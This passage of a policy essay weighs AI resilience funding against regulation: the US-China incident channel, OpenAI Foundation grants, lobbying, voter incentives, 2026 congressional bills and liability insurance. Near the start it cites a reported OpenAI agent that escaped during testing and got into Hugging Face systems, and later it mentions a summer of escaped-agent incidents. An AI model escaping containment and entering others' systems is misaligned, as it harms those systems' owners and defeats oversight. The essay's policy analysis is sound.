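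At that summit the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The American one refers to "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for any AI, and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

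Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

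The channel could help most when an accident looks like an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If such an agent had turned up in a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials would have had to guess whether Washington had sent it. A prompt call with technical details they could check might convince them that it was an accident. Either government could also use the channel to warn the other before a national shutdown.

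The agreement would do much less to reassure rivals about hardened data centers. A government seeking dominance would call its bunker civilian, just as an innocent one would, so rivals would have little reason to believe the claim without inspections. The agreement also commits the countries to far less than Mazarr wants, which is a promise that neither will attack the other's AI projects.

Even for accidents, somebody has to decide what to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". At the Geneva meeting, for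 example, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. In an emergency, the person who answers the call will need to understand what an escaped AI can do and have the authority to respond.

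## Money, lobbying and law: whether resilience displaces regulation

Whoever funds AI resilience influences what gets built, and much of the new money comes from AI companies and from a charity that owns part of one. Strict regulation could hurt these companies, so critics suspect that the funding earns them goodwill and makes binding rules less likely.

### Who pays

The biggest pledge is $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It covers both medical research and resilience, with no set split between them and no deadline. In March 2026, the foundation's chair, Taylor (2026), promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on medicine, jobs, resilience and community programs combined. In June, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants.

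The foundation's giving has sped up since. It approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to early December and paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That total again covers all the foundation's programs. Medical research received its first $100 million in April, and Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets in *Public Data for Health* in September. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 community nonprofits that will share $50 million.

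If the June resilience grants went ahead and no others followed, resilience received 13 percent of the billion. Its share may be higher, because the foundation may have approved more resilience grants since June.

Only part of the $130 million is for resilience in the usual sense. Of the program's four branches, biosecurity and cybersecurity fit that description, but AI model safety is mostly prevention, and research on how AI affects young people has little to do with catastrophes. If each branch received an equal share, about $65 million would go to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

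OpenAI the company made a larger promise on September 3, committing $1 billion to help water utilities, power companies, local governments and community banks defend themselves against cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). In October the British government put £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic are also contributing to the laboratory, but not in cash (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

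| Who pays | For what | Amount | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | All four branches of its resilience program | More than $130 million | Grants |
| OpenAI | Cyber defenses for essential services | $1 billion | Subsidized access to its own tools, training and support |
| British government | AI biosecurity laboratory | £100 million | Public money |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | The same laboratory | Up to £200 million | Credits and access to their models |

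About five-sixths of this is in kind, at $1.30 to the pound. A credit costs a company only the computing that the user consumes, which may be much less than the stated value. A utility that builds its defenses on one company's models may also become a paying customer. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* likewise presents access to the company's biology model as a contribution to resilience. The tools may be excellent, but these offers fit the pattern that Simons and colleagues found at Microsoft, where resilience was strongest when it matched the product strategy.

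Spending on prevention is harder to total because AI companies don't publish what they spend on alignment and safety testing. The best figures for spending outside the companies are from 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and the foundation Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research. In February 2026 OpenAI added $7.5 million to an international fund for alignment research, alongside Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon. Outside cash spending on resilience and on prevention seems to be roughly the same, at a few hundred million dollars a year or less. Including the companies' own safety research would probably put prevention well ahead.

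A few grants could support both prevention and resilience. The Hewlett Foundation is paying $3.4 million for research on how well AI models' test scores predict what people can do in a real biology laboratory, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. Regulators could use the answer to set limits on models, and health agencies could use it to decide what to prepare for.

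### Two complaints about the OpenAI Foundation

According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation was the largest charity in the United States by assets at the end of 2025, with a stake in OpenAI worth about $167 billion. It gave away about $41 million that year.

Some critics call the OpenAI Foundation's giving a distraction. Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world's richest charities. Now what?* (2026) contrasts the grants with OpenAI's fight against state AI laws. The foundation is supposed to have the final say on safety at OpenAI, but Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, told Vox that "they're never going to make a decision that is bad for the company".

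The foundation's finances give this complaint some force. If a strict law cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose almost $17 billion, or about 130 times its June resilience grants. Its directors might support such a law anyway, but the foundation would have a financial reason to oppose it.

It is less clear that the grants silence anyone. The first round went to more than 200 food banks, churches and other local groups, several of which belong to a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. The company has also funded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) to build an international system for sharing warnings about AI and biological weapons, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*. Three months later, NTI was still pointing out gaps in the new federal policy on DNA screening, but that policy binds DNA suppliers, so the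 criticism did not harm OpenAI.

The other complaint is that the foundation gives too little. *$1 billion is not enough*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an organization that expects superintelligence within a few years has no reason to save. It could give $10 billion this year and double the amount in each of the next three years, for a total of $150 billion. The foundation's first billion is about 0.6 percent of its stake in OpenAI. US law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be over $8 billion here. But the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, and much of its wealth is in shares it can't sell quickly.

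Commenters on the post doubted that anyone could spend tens of billions well at short notice. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, took years to reach $1 billion a year, and a sudden influx of money into AI safety might attract fraud and mediocre research. The post's author largely agreed about AI safety and suggested starting with charities that fight poverty and disease abroad.

This makes the complaint stronger for charity in general than for AI safety research. But some resilience measures are easy to buy. For example, $1 billion would buy 40 million reusable respirators at $25 each, and choosing them takes far less judgment than choosing alignment researchers. The foundation could therefore spend money faster on resilience than on prevention. That would please critics who want it to spend more, but worry those who call the spending a distraction.

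### Why resilience is cheap to support

Licensing can delay a model, reveal trade secrets and expose a company to lawsuits, while a vaccine stockpile does none of these. A company that wants to look responsible therefore has good reason to prefer resilience, even if nobody there is trying to weaken regulation.

It could also be a bargain as lobbying. If a rule would cost a company *X*, then spending *G* on resilience pays for itself when it lowers the chance of that rule by more than

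*G*/*X*

If *X* is $10 billion and *G* is $130 million, the chance has to fall by only 1.3 percentage points. No outsider could detect a change that small, and a donor who cared only about stopping pandemics would make the same grants. Nobody can therefore determine the motive from the size of the grants.

Politicians have a similar reason to choose resilience over limits on developers. Utilities and universities welcome resilience funding, while a licensing law antagonizes a rich industry.

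### What voters reward

Elections might correct this if voters noticed which governments had protected them. The best-known evidence on whether they do comes from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined county records of federal disaster spending with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared how the president's party did in counties that received more or less relief spending, which arrives after a disaster, and did the same for preparedness spending, which reduces the damage from the next one.

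Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even though they estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. By their estimate, each year's preparedness spending prevented about $2.9 billion of damage, nearly as much as the government spent on relief.

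The study has limits. Spending on preparedness was small and often invisible, so even voters who cared about it may not have noticed it. Floods and hurricanes also recur often enough for researchers to measure what preparedness prevents, which nobody can yet do for AI catastrophes.

The finding suggests that voters may give governments little credit for either resilience to AI catastrophe or prevention of it. An early warning system and a safety test both cost money now, and if they work, voters see no disaster. A government that neglected both and then paid generous compensation after an AI-driven blackout might do better at the polls than one that had prevented the blackout. So voters' habits favor relief over both resilience and regulation, but don't obviously favor resilience over regulation.

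Some resilience measures appeal to voters because they are useful in ordinary years, like the storm preparations that kept American civil defense popular. Regulation has the advantage of costing the treasury little, but the companies that pay for it know what it costs them, while the people it protects may never know that it protected them.

### Whether the companies that pay also oppose rules

OpenAI funds more resilience work than any other AI company, and it has resisted several binding rules. In 2024 it opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models, and according to Vox it was still fighting state legislation in 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, is a major backer of Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state regulation of AI. The group began in 2025 with more than $100 million, about as much as OpenAI's foundation's resilience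 grants.

However, OpenAI opposed the California bill well before the foundation had a resilience program, so the program can't have caused that opposition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also signed the open letter calling for compulsory DNA screening, which would regulate other companies.

Anthropic has gone further in supporting regulation. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. But in October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and argues that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. He fears that Congress would lose interest in the subject after passing it.

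If Hashim is right, the main threat to strong regulation is weak regulation. A company that wants to avoid strict limits can offer lawmakers a mild AI law, which would seem to meet their demands much better than a grant for air filters would. Resilience spending could still help persuade lawmakers to trust the company enough to accept its draft. If a company offered to fund defenses in exchange for a weaker bill, that would be much clearer evidence of displacement than either company's record so far.

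### Planning for the day after

In October 2026 several news sites reported that AI companies were preparing for a catastrophe. The story began with *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), which Axios published on October 9. The article relies mostly on unnamed industry insiders. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, and many thought it would happen within six to twelve months.

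Four and a half hours later, the British site Tech Times UK ran a stronger headline, *AI Companies Reportedly Expect a Major Disaster Within 12 Months* (2026). The article itself is more careful, noting that the timeline came from anonymous sources and that companies routinely plan for bad outcomes. OpenAI told Axios that its exercises cover a range of scenarios that "are not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment.

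These plans are mostly about politics rather than practical resilience, such as restoring water supplies. Curi writes that the planning focuses mainly on racing to educate members of Congress. Executives saw no chance of regulation passing at the time and wanted to shape the laws that leaders would turn to after a disaster.

The report is still useful evidence of what companies expect. They apparently think a disaster would create strong demand for regulation and that early drafts would have an advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares want officials to have a response ready for the same reason. If executives believed resilience spending alone could hold off regulation, they would have less need to prepare for the backlash.

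The insiders' expectations also show how resilience could displace regulation later. They predicted that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down but would face a fragile economy that depends on AI investment, and open models that anyone can already download. According to Curi, most cybersecurity professionals think only defensive AI can solve the problem of open models. After an attack, companies could use that argument to ask for more money for AI defenses and fewer limits on AI. They would be partly right, since no law can recall a downloaded model, but the argument does not apply to more capable, unreleased models.

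### Three bills and a compact

Congress's bills give a rough test of whether resilience has displaced regulation, because funding for resilience and proposals for regulation both grew during 2026. In June, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By December there were three stronger proposals, none of which would override stricter state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

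All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power for the government to block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

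The proposals therefore became stricter while AI companies were spending more on resilience. This is only modest evidence against displacement, because a summer of incidents with escaped AI agents probably pushed Congress toward regulation much harder than any grant could have pushed it away. The proposals also may not become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

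The three proposals are almost entirely about prevention, but they would also help people prepare. A regulator that tests models before release can warn hospitals and software companies about new capabilities, which would lengthen Toner's adaptation buffer. The SAFE AI Act leaves a gap that resilience would have to fill. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, while open models trail the best closed ones by six or seven months in cyber skills. If that lag holds, anyone could download a model with the cyber skills of the best closed model from the day the bill passed, about a year before most of the rules took effect.

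The executive branch was already doing some prevention and some resilience work. Hashim and colleagues report that in the first week of December, the White House gave leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, and the National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new weaknesses. The audits are a preventive measure, while the upgrades build resilience, and neither seems to have delayed the other.

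Britain's record is more ambiguous. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The first three are mostly prevention, though incident reports would also help people prepare.

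But a compact is a statement of principles, and Burnham indicated that it should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). Britain has therefore funded a biosecurity laboratory with help from two AI companies while putting off a law that might bind them. Burnham's stated priority suggests that the government is waiting for other countries, although a critic could say it traded the delay for the companies' help. A government that feared driving AI companies abroad would wait with or without a laboratory.

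### Making developers pay for defenses

Resilience would be less likely to displace regulation if paying for it gave developers a reason to be careful. A voluntary grant doesn't, because its size doesn't depend on how dangerous the donor's models are. A tax on AI revenue would raise more money, but it wouldn't depend on the danger either. It would also give the agencies that run the defenses a reason to want a bigger AI industry, much as the OpenAI Foundation gains when OpenAI grows.

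Charging developers according to the risk they create would reward care, as a risk-based insurance premium does, but the reward would shrink as public defenses improved. Suppose a developer's models add a 0.5 percent chance each year of a $100 billion disaster, or $500 million in expected damage, and $150 million of extra safety work would halve that chance.

| How the government charges the developer | What the safety work saves the developer | Does it do the work? |
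|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | Nothing | No |
| Expected damage | $250 million | Yes |
| Expected damage, after public defenses halve it | $125 million | No |

In the last row, better defenses have lowered the charge and made the safety work unprofitable. If $100 billion is the full cost of the disaster, this is the right result, because the work would cost more than the damage it prevented. It would be the wrong result if the same work also reduced the chance of extinction. No charge can cover extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the money. Charges can therefore replace some rules about survivable disasters, but unrecoverable ones still need direct limits.

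Measuring the risk is harder. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests copying terrorism insurance. The federal government has for years required insurers to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them, and could ask for the same estimates for severe AI incidents. Insurers would then have a figure for the damage but not for the probability, and they need both to set a premium. The exercise could still be valuable for resilience. If insurers estimated their losses from the same attack with and without manual backups at power stations, the difference would show what the backups were worth.

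Gabriel Weil, also writing for AI Frontiers, prefers compulsory liability insurance to safety auditors chosen by developers. An insurer that approves a dangerous model loses its own money, while an auditor that does so may lose some reputation. The SAFE AI Act would create liability for insurers to cover. As described, though, that liability applies to a model's unintended actions, so it fits an escaped agent better than deliberate misuse by a criminal.

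American nuclear power offers a precedent for combining these ideas. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each reactor operator must buy insurance, and if an accident at any reactor costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. This gives them a reason to care about one another's safety. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, which would compensate victims and might also pay for defenses in advance. But the act caps what the nuclear industry owes, and Congress has to decide what to do about any damage beyond that. A cap in an AI law would weaken companies' incentive to prevent the largest disasters, so the level of the cap would matter as much as whether the fund exists.
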